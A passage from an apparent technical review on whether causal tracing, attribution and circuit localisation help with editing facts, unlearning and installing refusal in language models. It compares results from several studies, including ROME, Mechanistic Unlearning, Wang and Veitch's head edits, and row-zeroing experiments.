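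The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns traces of individual facts, not the averaged traces that ROME relies on. In the combined regressions, any average difference between layers counts towards the layer, not tracing. Hase and colleagues accept that averaged traces helped draw attention to MLP layers and to the subject's last token, where ROME also works best.

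The best layer also depends on what the editor cares about. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short texts beginning "*subject* is a", then measured how much less probable the edit made them. This is a rough measure of damage to the model's other knowledge of the subject. Editing later layers generally did less damage on this measure, the opposite of the pattern for the other scores. Including it in the average made the layers' scores more alike and moved the best layers slightly towards the middle.

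### Making the edit more like the trace

Causal tracing measures what restores the old answer when the subject is corrupted, while a standard edit inserts a new answer when the subject is intact. This mismatch could hide a real connection between tracing results and editing success, so Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems. For one of their prompts, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the right answer is Spain and the standard edit inserts Sweden.

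They applied four methods to each problem: ROME, MEMIT on five layers, fine-tuning on one layer, and fine-tuning on five, with a limit on the change in both kinds of fine-tuning. For each problem, the table shows how much more of the variation in rewrite score is explained by the layer and the tracing result together than by the layer alone, for the method with the largest gain.

| Problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing (points) |
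|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the standard edit) | Make "Sweden" likely | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives for a corrupted subject | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely although the subject is corrupted | 3.2 |

The most surprising result is that the traces were almost no help with erasure, since someone who wants to remove a fact has more reason to look for its location than someone who only wants to overwrite it.

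Fact forcing has little practical use, but it uses the same corrupted input as tracing, which seems to produce the connection. The 3.2 points come from fine-tuning five layers, where tracing explained about 9% of the variance that the layer did not explain. With ROME, tracing added only 0.3 points. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

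### Why an edit can work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems. Tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, which may not be where changing the weights would best alter the answer.

They also suggest that an edit at one layer can override information carried at others. Suppose layers 16 to 20 each add 1 to the score for "Seattle" and no other layer contributes. Tracing will identify those five layers. ROME edits layer 6, using gradient descent to find a value that makes the whole model answer "Paris". The search accounts for the later layers, so it continues until the edit adds more than 5 to the score for "Paris". The edit succeeds even though layer 6 contributed nothing to the original answer.

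This explanation fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that ROME suppresses old facts instead of erasing them, but it leaves a puzzle that Hase and colleagues acknowledge. ROME can insert a fact at almost any depth, even though swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and some of them happen to do so.

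If overriding is common, a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reach a similar conclusion about behaviours by editing random locations. Some later work therefore uses separate tests for whether a component affects the output and whether it is a good place to edit. For example, *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes identities from models that process images and text, supplements causal tracing by transplanting weights and analysing interference.

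### Editing the layers that look facts up

A different kind of localisation might still help. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing is a poor guide, but blame its focus on the output. Components with a large effect on the output may only extract and format an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. Changing them blocks one way of expressing the fact, but the model can still express it in other ways.

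Guo and colleagues build on earlier work that divides recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the subject to its representation, such as the sport an athlete plays. In the extraction stage, attention heads and later MLP layers move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. Guo and colleagues propose editing only the lookup layers.

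For athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the sport from the activations at each layer. The probes' accuracy rose quickly over layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes, so they first found the components that directly affect the answer, and then the MLPs with the largest effect on it through those components.

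The second procedure still measures effects on the output, but only along certain paths, so output-based and mechanism-based localisation differ less for CounterFact than for sports.

The edits were ordinary fine-tuning restricted to the chosen components. The model was trained to give the new answers, answer correctly on other facts, and predict general text well. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with components chosen by output-based methods (causal tracing or attribution patching), random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The lookup, output-based and random selections had the same number of trainable weights.

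### Sports and CounterFact results

The sports data cover 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. In one test, Guo and colleagues made the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and lower is better in the first two columns.

| Components trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
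|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

Editing guided by attribution patching appears to remove the fact completely when the model is tested with the original prompt, but the model still picks the right sport 76.7% of the time when the question is multiple choice. Training the lookup layers instead avoids this problem.

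However, training the whole model mostly does the same. Choosing the lookup layers lowers multiple-choice accuracy by another 8.6 points and keeps MMLU 1.8 points higher, which is a real advantage but far smaller than the one over causal tracing. Most of the difference between the lookup and tracing rows comes from tracing doing much worse than no localisation at all.

Editing the random components did not make the model forget the facts even on the original prompt, so they are not a useful control here. This may be partly because Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for the lookup layers, the components chosen by causal tracing and the whole model, then reused those settings for the other sets of components, including the random ones.

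The other tests replaced facts instead of removing them:

- **Wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes.** Every choice of components did about equally well on the original prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than any other choice.
- **Golf for every athlete in one sport.** The choices performed about equally, with a slight advantage for the lookup layers on multiple-choice questions.
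- **New answers for 16 or 64 CounterFact facts.** Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions and rephrasings, and changed slightly fewer neighbouring facts. When the researchers edited 64 facts in four batches, random components did better on rephrasings.

These averages cover all three models. Part of the lookup layers' advantage could come from the number of weights an edit changes, so Guo and colleagues also learned masks that set individual weights to zero and compared masks of equal size. The lookup layers again did best on multiple-choice questions, but on CounterFact there was no significant difference for rephrasings or neighbouring facts.

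### Relearning and traces of the old answer

To see whether the edits had removed the facts or only hidden them, Guo and colleagues retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. If these figures are accuracies, 20% is below the one-third expected from guessing among three sports, so there is no sign that the old facts returned after the lookup-layer edits.

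The comparison with simpler baselines is again less favourable. Training the whole model, all MLPs, random MLPs or random components was competitive with training the lookup layers in this test. On CounterFact, no more than 7% of the old answers returned whichever components were trained, so the relearning test couldn't distinguish between the choices.

Guo and colleagues also trained probes on unedited athletes, then used the probes to read the sport from the model's activations for edited athletes. Probes on some early layers found the original sport almost every time after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers.

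Some of this difference follows from the method. A layer's activations depend only on the weights up to that layer, so editing later layers can't change probe results in earlier ones. The lookup layers are early, and Guo and colleagues selected them for sports because probe accuracy rises there. The probe results confirm that the edit changed the representation it targeted, but the multiple-choice results are better evidence that targeting it was worthwhile.

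### A narrower claim for localisation

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit works on the prompt used to make it, and on that test Guo and colleagues also found hardly any difference between locations. Editing the lookup layers works better when the format of the question changes. Hase and colleagues tested rephrasings, but not multiple-choice questions.

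Guo and colleagues also choose components for a whole task, so their results don't show that locating each fact separately would help. The lookup layers in Llama-3-8B (2 to 8) include all of MEMIT's usual default layers (4 to 8), so a block of early MLP layers chosen without analysis might have done just as well. The random-MLP baseline doesn't test this, because random layers may not be early.

Causal tracing also selected different components in the tests by Guo and colleagues than in ROME, which edits the early site at the subject. It mostly selected later MLPs in Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, although it found some of the lookup layers in Gemma-2-9B. Its poor results are therefore a good reason not to fine-tune whichever components have the largest effect on the output, but they aren't a test of the layers that ROME edits.

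The evidence supports a more modest claim, that fine-tuning the layers where the model adds a fact to the subject's representation makes an edit hold up better when the question is asked in a different form. The evidence is strongest for athletes and their sports. An editor has to understand how the model recalls a fact before choosing which layers to fine-tune.

### One layer for every fact

Knowing exactly where to edit each fact would improve editing surprisingly little on the standard test. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and compared the best result for each fact with the result from the best single layer for the whole dataset. Each cell gives the percentage success on the edited prompt, first with the best layer for each fact and then with the single fixed layer.

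| Model | zsRE | CounterFact | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.0 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 98.7 | 89.0 / 82.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 96.9 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100.0 / 97.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 93.0 / 85.4 |

The first figure in each cell comes from trying every layer and keeping the best, so no method of locating individual facts could beat it. Such a method could gain at most 2.4 points over a fixed layer on zsRE and CounterFact, and at most 7.6 points on WikiBio, which has longer texts. The possible gain might be larger for rephrasings, which this comparison doesn't cover.

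Choosing the fixed layer well matters more. On WikiBio, the layer picked by averaged causal traces reached only 68.9% in GPT-2 XL and 68.2% in Gemma 3, well below the best fixed layer. Datta and colleagues propose a different attribution score, which compares the gradients of the loss on the old answer $K_i$ and the new answer $K_i'$ for each query $Q_i$:

$$S_l = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_l} L(Q_i, K_i)^\top\, \nabla_{\theta_l} L(Q_i, K_i')$$

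Here $\theta_l$ is the weights of layer $l$, and the editor picks the layer with the highest score. Unlike causal tracing, the score depends on the new answer. Choosing the layer this way raised success in GPT-2 XL from 68.9% to 74.8% on WikiBio and from 94.2% to 95.9% on CounterFact. Its average advantage over causal tracing in that model, across datasets, editing methods and measures, was about 2%.

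Choosing the layer by attribution worked better than choosing it at random in these tests. On zsRE, success on rephrasings in GPT-2 XL was 81.5% when the gradient score was used to choose the layer and averaged 59.2% over three random layers. In Gemma 3, the figures were 88.0% and 76.9%. Causal tracing also beat random choice, though by less.

The practical alternative is to try every layer on a small sample of facts. Datta and colleagues chose layers this way using a tenth of a dataset, and these worked nearly as well on the remaining facts as layers chosen using those facts directly. The gradient score is roughly 30 to 60 times faster than this search, but the best layers depended mainly on the model rather than the dataset, so one search per model may be enough.

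*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also tested edits directly, using MEMIT to change 500 facts at once while varying the token and the layers. In the diffusion models, edits worked best at the subject's last token and much less well after the subject, as the traces suggested. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but didn't match them exactly, so the researchers selected layers by how well editing worked.

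*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares editing the layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers, in a version of Gemma 3 that processes both images and text. The two choices scored within half a point of each other on reliability, generality and locality. Editing the traced layers scored higher on a finer-grained test of generalisation (75.0% versus 70.9%) but lower on the matching test of locality (17.4% versus 19.8%).

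The best depth can also change with the kind of edit. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B invented facts by training LoRA additions in an early, middle or late block of layers. On questions that required applying the new facts beyond the trained pattern, accuracy was 20.4% with early layers, 63.1% with late layers and 82.0% with all layers. Late layers also beat early ones on these questions in all four other models they tested. These results seem to conflict with the advice to edit early lookup layers, but the tasks differ because an invented fact has no old answer to replace. Compared with training all layers, training only the late ones made the model 23.8 points better at not applying the new facts where they didn't belong.

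### Facts planted in known weights

All these studies compare edits with an estimate of where a fact is stored, and the estimate may be wrong. A weak relation between the estimated location and how well edits work there could mean that location doesn't matter, or that the method failed to find the right one. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test whether restricting unlearning to particular weights helps remove knowledge, and concluded that it doesn't reliably help.

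In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. They trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's texts could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could update all of them. The goal was to make the models forget three groups and retain the other three.

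They then ran several unlearning methods and scored each one by how well its weight changes picked out the weights that held the facts to be forgotten. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight that held those facts ranks above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method was SimNPO, which uses gradients and doesn't try to locate the facts. It scored 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which restrict their changes to selected components, were no more precise, even within those components.

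SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the email addresses well, which supports Hase and colleagues' view that an edit can succeed without finding where the fact is stored. The methods differed more when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning the models on other people's details. Many addresses returned after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, some after SimNPO, and the fewest after a simple gradient method that was given the weights to change. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the gradient method did.

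This is the best evidence that knowing a fact's location accurately can help, at least when the aim is to erase the fact rather than replace the answer. But the conditions were ideal, because the experiment put the facts to forget and the facts to keep in separate weights. An edit confined to the right weights was therefore unlikely to do much damage. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may not store facts so separately, and suggest confining sensitive information to chosen weights during training so that it is easier to remove later.

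## Comparing attribution-chosen components with random ones

An edit to components chosen by attribution can succeed for reasons unrelated to the choice. Suppose a model answers 30% of a set of questions truthfully, and 60% after an edit to 16 attention heads chosen by attribution. If the same edit to 16 random heads gives 55%, the choice of heads accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point gain. Without testing random heads, a researcher would wrongly credit attribution with the whole gain.

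It is realistic to worry that random components might work as well as those chosen by attribution, because Hase and colleagues found that ROME can insert a fact at almost any depth. But random components sometimes do much worse, as Zhao and colleagues found when they trained random connections instead of a traced circuit.

### What a control has to match

A random control should change the same number and type of components as the real edit, since an MLP matrix usually has many more weights than an attention head. The editor should also tune both edits equally, which Guo and colleagues didn't do for their random components.

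The random components also need to come from the same layers as the chosen ones. If editing the chosen components works better than editing components drawn at random from the whole network, the attribution method may only have found the right layers. A layer-matched control randomly picks as many components from each layer as the attribution-guided edit uses there.

The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If attribution did no better than random selection, the chosen set would still beat all $m$ random sets with probability $1/(m+1)$, which is 25% for three draws and 5% for 19. A large gap between the chosen set and the random sets can make up for a small number of draws, but only if the random sets' results don't vary much.

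### Truthfulness in Alpaca-7B

Wang and Veitch started from inference-time intervention, a method that steers a model towards truthful answers. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The method trains a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from false ones, and keeps the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, it adds a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. This vector is the difference between the head's average output on truthful answers and on false ones, multiplied by a strength that the editor chooses.

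Wang and Veitch compared the 16 probed heads with 16 random sets of the same size. They scored the answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two scores, so that a model couldn't do well by giving noncommittal answers. The probed heads gave clearly higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The probe and the edit use the same activations, so this random control is less convincing than it looks. If a head's outputs on truthful and false answers are hard to tell apart, the probe does badly and the difference between their averages is mostly noise. The simple edit is then likely to fail at that head, even if some other edit there would work.

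Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They trained the model on pairs of answers to the same question, raising the probability of the truthful answer relative to the false one up to a set limit. The edit to a layer's output $r$ has the form

$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

where $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the matrix that maps head $h$ back to the residual stream, and $S$ is the set of heads to edit. Training finds the vectors $a$ and $b_h$. The result is a rank-one change to the layer's weights.

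With this edit, training only the 16 probed heads worked about as well as training every head. Wang and Veitch call training every head "full fine-tuning", but it makes only rank-one changes to the attention output matrices. Training the random heads often worked just as well, including heads that had barely affected the answers under the simple edit.

They then edited single heads. Of 24 that they picked at random, 5 matched training every head, and none of those 5 had an accurate probe. This would explain why random sets of 16 work so reliably. If about a fifth of all heads are good enough alone, the chance that 16 random ones include at least one of them is

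$$1 - \left(\tfrac{19}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.98$$

assuming that the other heads in the set do no harm.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. That seems right for edits optimised by training. Some locations are still better than others, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. An attribution method that could pick out the other 5 would help someone who wanted to edit only one head, but probing doesn't pick them out.

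The single-head edits are also only partly local. Each edit writes to the residual stream through one head, but its strength can depend on every head in the layer through the factor $\langle a, o\rangle$.

The probed heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers, not by judging what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may be special for what the model "knows" and not for what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

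### Fine-tuning only the located components

A random control is just as important when the edit is ordinary fine-tuning with most of the model frozen. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran one with Mistral 7B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. Their components are single weight matrices in attention heads and MLP layers. Before training, they looked for the circuit behind a task, which is the set of connections between components that change the output most when patched. They then trained the model simultaneously on that task and on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions they used to represent the abilities they wanted to preserve.

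Chen and colleagues compared three versions of this training: all components, the 800 in the circuit, and 800 random ones with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic, training only the circuit gave higher accuracy than training all components, but not substantially higher than training the random ones. Freezing most of the model evidently helped, whichever part stayed trainable. They suggest that having fewer weights to adjust makes the optimisation easier.

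The arithmetic runs are poor evidence about whether the training preserves other abilities. In a follow-up with circuits of different sizes, accuracy on OpenBookQA was between 24% and 27% whether the researchers trained located or random components. Guessing would give 25%, since each question has four options.

They also tested unlearning on one task that requires knowledge (WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions) and one that requires a skill (induction, which means continuing a pattern from earlier in the text). An example of induction is completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". They measured forgetting as 1 minus accuracy on the task.

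| Task to forget | Components trained | Forgetting | Accuracy on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | 0.685 | 0.467 |
| Biology | Random | 0.716 | 0.441 |
| Biology | Located | 0.736 | 0.457 |
| Induction | All | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Induction | Random | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Induction | Located | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The located components outperformed the random ones by 2 points on biology and by 0.3 on induction. Random components produced over half of the improvement on biology and nearly all of it on induction.

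### Circuits that move during training

Chen and colleagues explain the weak results by arguing that a circuit found before training is out of date by the end of it. To measure the change, they estimate the effect $I$ of each connection on the output before and after training, and add up the differences:

$$D = \sum_{e} \big|I_{\text{before}}(e) - I_{\text{after}}(e)\big|$$

When they trained all components, $D$ was larger for attention than for MLP layers (0.84 against 0.57 for biology, and 1.25 against 0.89 for induction). They associate attention with skills and MLP layers with knowledge. On this view, localisation seems to work in fact-editing research because the circuits for facts change slowly, so an earlier localisation of them is still roughly right.

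In one test, the researchers trained the model only on examples it already answered correctly, and the connections in its circuits still changed. However, $D$ also grows when the same connections become stronger or weaker, so a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the model has started using different components for the task.

The evidence comparing knowledge and skills is also limited, since it comes mainly from one task of each kind. On induction, even the random components reached 95% forgetting, so the located components had little room to do better.

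A more convincing test used circuits found after training. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model on arithmetic, located the circuit in the fine-tuned model, then trained only those components in the original model. This gave clearly higher accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA. The result supports the idea that the choice of components matters and that the components chosen earlier were the wrong ones, though only for arithmetic. The method isn't practical, because it requires the full training run that localisation was supposed to replace.

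Chen and colleagues also report that located components start to outperform random ones once the circuit grows to 3,000 or 3,500 components. By then the circuit includes nearly 80% of components, so it shares most of them with any random set of that size. Arithmetic accuracy was between 71% and 76% for both choices at every size they tried, so the crossover is hard to distinguish from noise.

Circuits moving during training should be less of a problem for a one-step edit such as an ablation. The ablation changes the same model that the attribution method measured, and no training follows that could move the task to other components.

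### Zeroing weight rows

The best evidence that attribution can choose components well comes from a one-step edit. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) ranked the rows of a language model's weight matrices by importance and set some of them to zero, without further training. They tested every ranking with this same edit, on five models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

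Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), both attribution methods, each gave one ranking, and a third ranking averaged the ranks from those two. The alternatives were a random ranking and rankings by weight size, by the size of a row's average output, and by Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies the size of the weights by the size of their inputs.

If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. The table shows the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B after removing 30% of its rows. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column shows the rank correlation between importance scores computed from 8 texts and those computed from 128.

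| Ranking | Least important rows removed | Most important rows removed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

Attribution was far better at finding rows that the model could do without, both in this model and in the other four. Wanda gave almost the same ranking from 8 texts as from 128 (last column), but removing rows according to that ranking ruined the model, so getting the same result twice doesn't show that an attribution method works.

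Layer-matched controls complicate this result. When Eswar and colleagues removed random rows from the layers that integrated gradients had chosen, perplexity was 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows integrated gradients chose, so the choice of rows within each layer mattered a great deal. For LRP, random rows in the same layers gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 from LRP's own rows. LRP's advantage over the simple baselines therefore seems to come from choosing the right layers, which a control that ignored layers would not have shown.

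### Installing refusal

Eswar and colleagues then used the same edit to try to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often. They looked for rows that push the model towards complying.

The researchers took 64 pairs of matched harmful and harmless requests and measured how strongly the model favoured opening words such as "Unfortunately" over words such as "Sure". They used attribution to score each row by how much it pushed the model towards compliance. They then subtracted each row's score on harmless requests from its score on harmful ones to find the rows that mattered specifically for complying with harmful requests. They also lowered the scores of rows that the model needs for ordinary text, then zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

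The next table compares rows chosen using LRP with random rows from the same layers in Llama 3.1 8B. It gives the percentage of harmful requests that the edited model refused. The control is the average of three random draws.

| Topic | Rows zeroed (%) | LRP's rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2 | 81.4 | 27.4 |
| Crime | 2 | 92.6 | 26.4 |
| Adult content | 1 | 49.8 | 4.3 |
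| Medical | 10 | 76.8 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 10 | 56.0 | 0.5 |

LRP's choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered here. There were only three random draws per topic, but even the best was far below LRP on every topic. Random rows made the model less safe on hate, where the unedited model refused 48.8% of requests.

The control used the number of rows and the protection for ordinary text that the researchers had tuned for LRP. Those settings probably don't explain its weaker result, because a separate random ranking with its own tuning reached only 5% to 38%. Ranking rows by average output lowered refusals on every topic.

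The results for medical and legal requests deserve less weight because zeroing 10% of the rows reduced accuracy on school maths problems to about zero, so both comparisons were between badly damaged models. The edits for hate and crime are good tests of attribution but poor safety edits. They lowered maths accuracy by 22 to 34 points and raised refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful from 30% to between 57% and 88%.

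LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusal, but through largely different rows. Of all the rows that either method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both lists, compared with about 0.5% for random lists. This is another example of redundancy, since attribution found a set of rows that works but not the only one. Integrated gradients did better in 9 of 10 comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, while the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

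### Steer2Edit

A method can beat its competitors without showing that its choice of components was responsible. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into a set of small weight edits. The vector $v$ is the difference between a layer's average output when the model shows a behaviour and when it doesn't. Each attention head and MLP neuron then gets a score for how well its average output lines up with that vector,

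$$g_i = \cos(v_i,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

where $W_i$ is the component's output matrix and $\mu_i$ its average input. The edit to each component is

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v_i \hat k_i^\top$$

Here $\hat v_i$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat k_i$ is $W_i^\top v_i$ scaled in the same way, which makes the edit strongest on inputs where the component already pushes along $v$. The strength $\lambda_i$ is zero for any component whose score is smaller in size than a cut-off $t = \rho\alpha$. For the others, it has the same sign as the score and the size

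$$|\lambda_i| = \frac{|g_i| - t}{\rho - t}$$

The editor chooses $\rho$ and $\alpha$ to control how large the edits are and how many components they affect.

For example, if $\rho = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the cut-off is 0.2. A head with a score of 0.5 gets an edit of size $(0.5 - 0.2)/0.2 = 1.5$, which strengthens its contribution. A head with a score of −0.3 gets an edit of −0.5, which weakens its contribution, and a head with a score of 0.1 is not edited.

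Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three methods that add steering vectors while the model runs. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, Steer2Edit outperformed the best of them by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. In Llama 2 7B, refusals under attack rose from 49.9% to 88.2%, but average accuracy on other tasks fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

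Unlike steering, Steer2Edit chooses components, gives each one its own strength, and makes the change depend on the input, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of location. A control for location would shuffle the strengths $\lambda_i$ among heads or neurons in the same layer, changing nothing else. None of the five variants in the ablation study does this.

One variant replaces the gradual cut-off with a hard one and keeps the same number of top-scoring components. Since both versions rank components by the same score, they should edit the same ones. Yet the combined measure of behaviour and general ability fell from 0.427 to 0.271, so the size of each edit matters a lot even when the edited components stay the same. Removing the normalisation from the score gave a much lower result, 0.039, but this changes both which components are edited and how large the edits are.

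The comparison between component types comes closest to testing whether location matters. Editing only attention heads worked much better than editing only MLP neurons for refusal and truthfulness, and the reverse was true for shortening the reasoning. This is evidence that the type of component matters, but the shuffled control is needed to test whether the score identifies the right heads among all the heads.

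### A direct test of "better attribution, better editing"

If editing attribution-chosen components works better than editing random ones, attribution helps in choosing what to edit. Testing the stronger claim, that more accurate attribution leads to better edits, requires varying the accuracy of the scores while keeping the model, the fault, the type of edit and the number of components fixed.

Shah and colleagues provide most of what such a test needs. They measured how accurately COAR and four other methods predict the effects of ablations, and their editing method uses the scores in a simple way. But their main editing experiments all use COAR's scores, so the success of those edits doesn't show how much the accuracy of the scores contributed. Shah and colleagues count the edits as support for the view that localisation helps editing. The edits do give it some support, since editing the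 located components changed the behaviour as intended.

To run the test, one could choose components for the same Waterbirds edit with COAR, leave-one-out, a gradient method and layer-matched random draws. Comparing different methods has a drawback, however, because they differ in more than accuracy. A cleaner way is to weaken one set of scores. Fitting COAR to fewer ablations does this, but slowly: on CIFAR-10, using a fifth as many lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65. Adding noise gives full control. If $w$ holds the original scores, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

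$$\tilde w = c\,w + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;\epsilon$$

has a correlation of $c$ with the originals when $\epsilon$ is random noise on the same scale.

As a simple model, suppose the components' true effects are normally distributed, add up, and have a correlation of $c$ with their attribution scores. The top 1% of components by score then have an average true effect $2.67c$ standard deviations above the mean.

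| Correlation between scores and true effects | Average true effect of the chosen 1% (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.65 (COAR on ImageNet) | 1.73 |
| 0.34 (leave-one-out on ImageNet) | 0.91 |
| 0 (random choice) | 0 |

On these assumptions, ablating the same number of components would have nearly twice the effect with COAR's accuracy as with leave-one-out's. Real effects probably don't follow a normal distribution. If a few components matter far more than the rest, even weak scores might be enough to identify them, and extra accuracy would add little. If components are redundant, their effects would not add up as assumed.

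Two existing comparisons come close to this test. Eswar and colleagues used the same edit with different attribution methods, although they tuned the number of rows separately for each method. Ranking rows by average output was very inaccurate at identifying those that matter for general language ability, and it failed to install refusal. Between the two attribution methods, accuracy didn't predict the better edit. Integrated gradients found dispensable rows in Llama 3.1 8B with much less damage than LRP (a perplexity of 98 against 830), but the two did equally well at installing refusal in the chat version of that model. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the accuracy test and the refusal edit measured different things.

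Chen and colleagues used three methods to find circuits, then fine-tuned each circuit. ACDC removes connections one at a time and measures the effect of each removal. EAP estimates the same effects from gradients, as attribution patching does, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. The table gives the percentage accuracy after fine-tuning. The gender task is to choose the right pronoun for a name.

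| Method for finding the circuit | Arithmetic | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71 | 88 |
| EAP | 73 | 91 |
| EdgePruning | 74 | 84 |

The gradient estimate did slightly better than direct measurement on both tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning also follows gradients, so EAP tends to pick components that training is about to use. If so, the most accurate description of the current model may not be the best guide to where to train it. However, they didn't measure how accurate each circuit was, and the differences are small.

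Choosing components by attribution probably matters most when the edit can't compensate for a bad choice. Eswar and colleagues found large differences between chosen and random rows when they zeroed them, a fixed edit that can't adapt. Optimised edits did compensate with Wang and Veitch's random heads and in Chen and colleagues' arithmetic runs. MCircKE is an exception, since training random connections did far worse than training its circuits, but that comparison used multi-step questions that weren't in the training data. A direct test should therefore include both a fixed edit and an optimised one, and score each on new kinds of questions as well as on the examples that prompted the edit.
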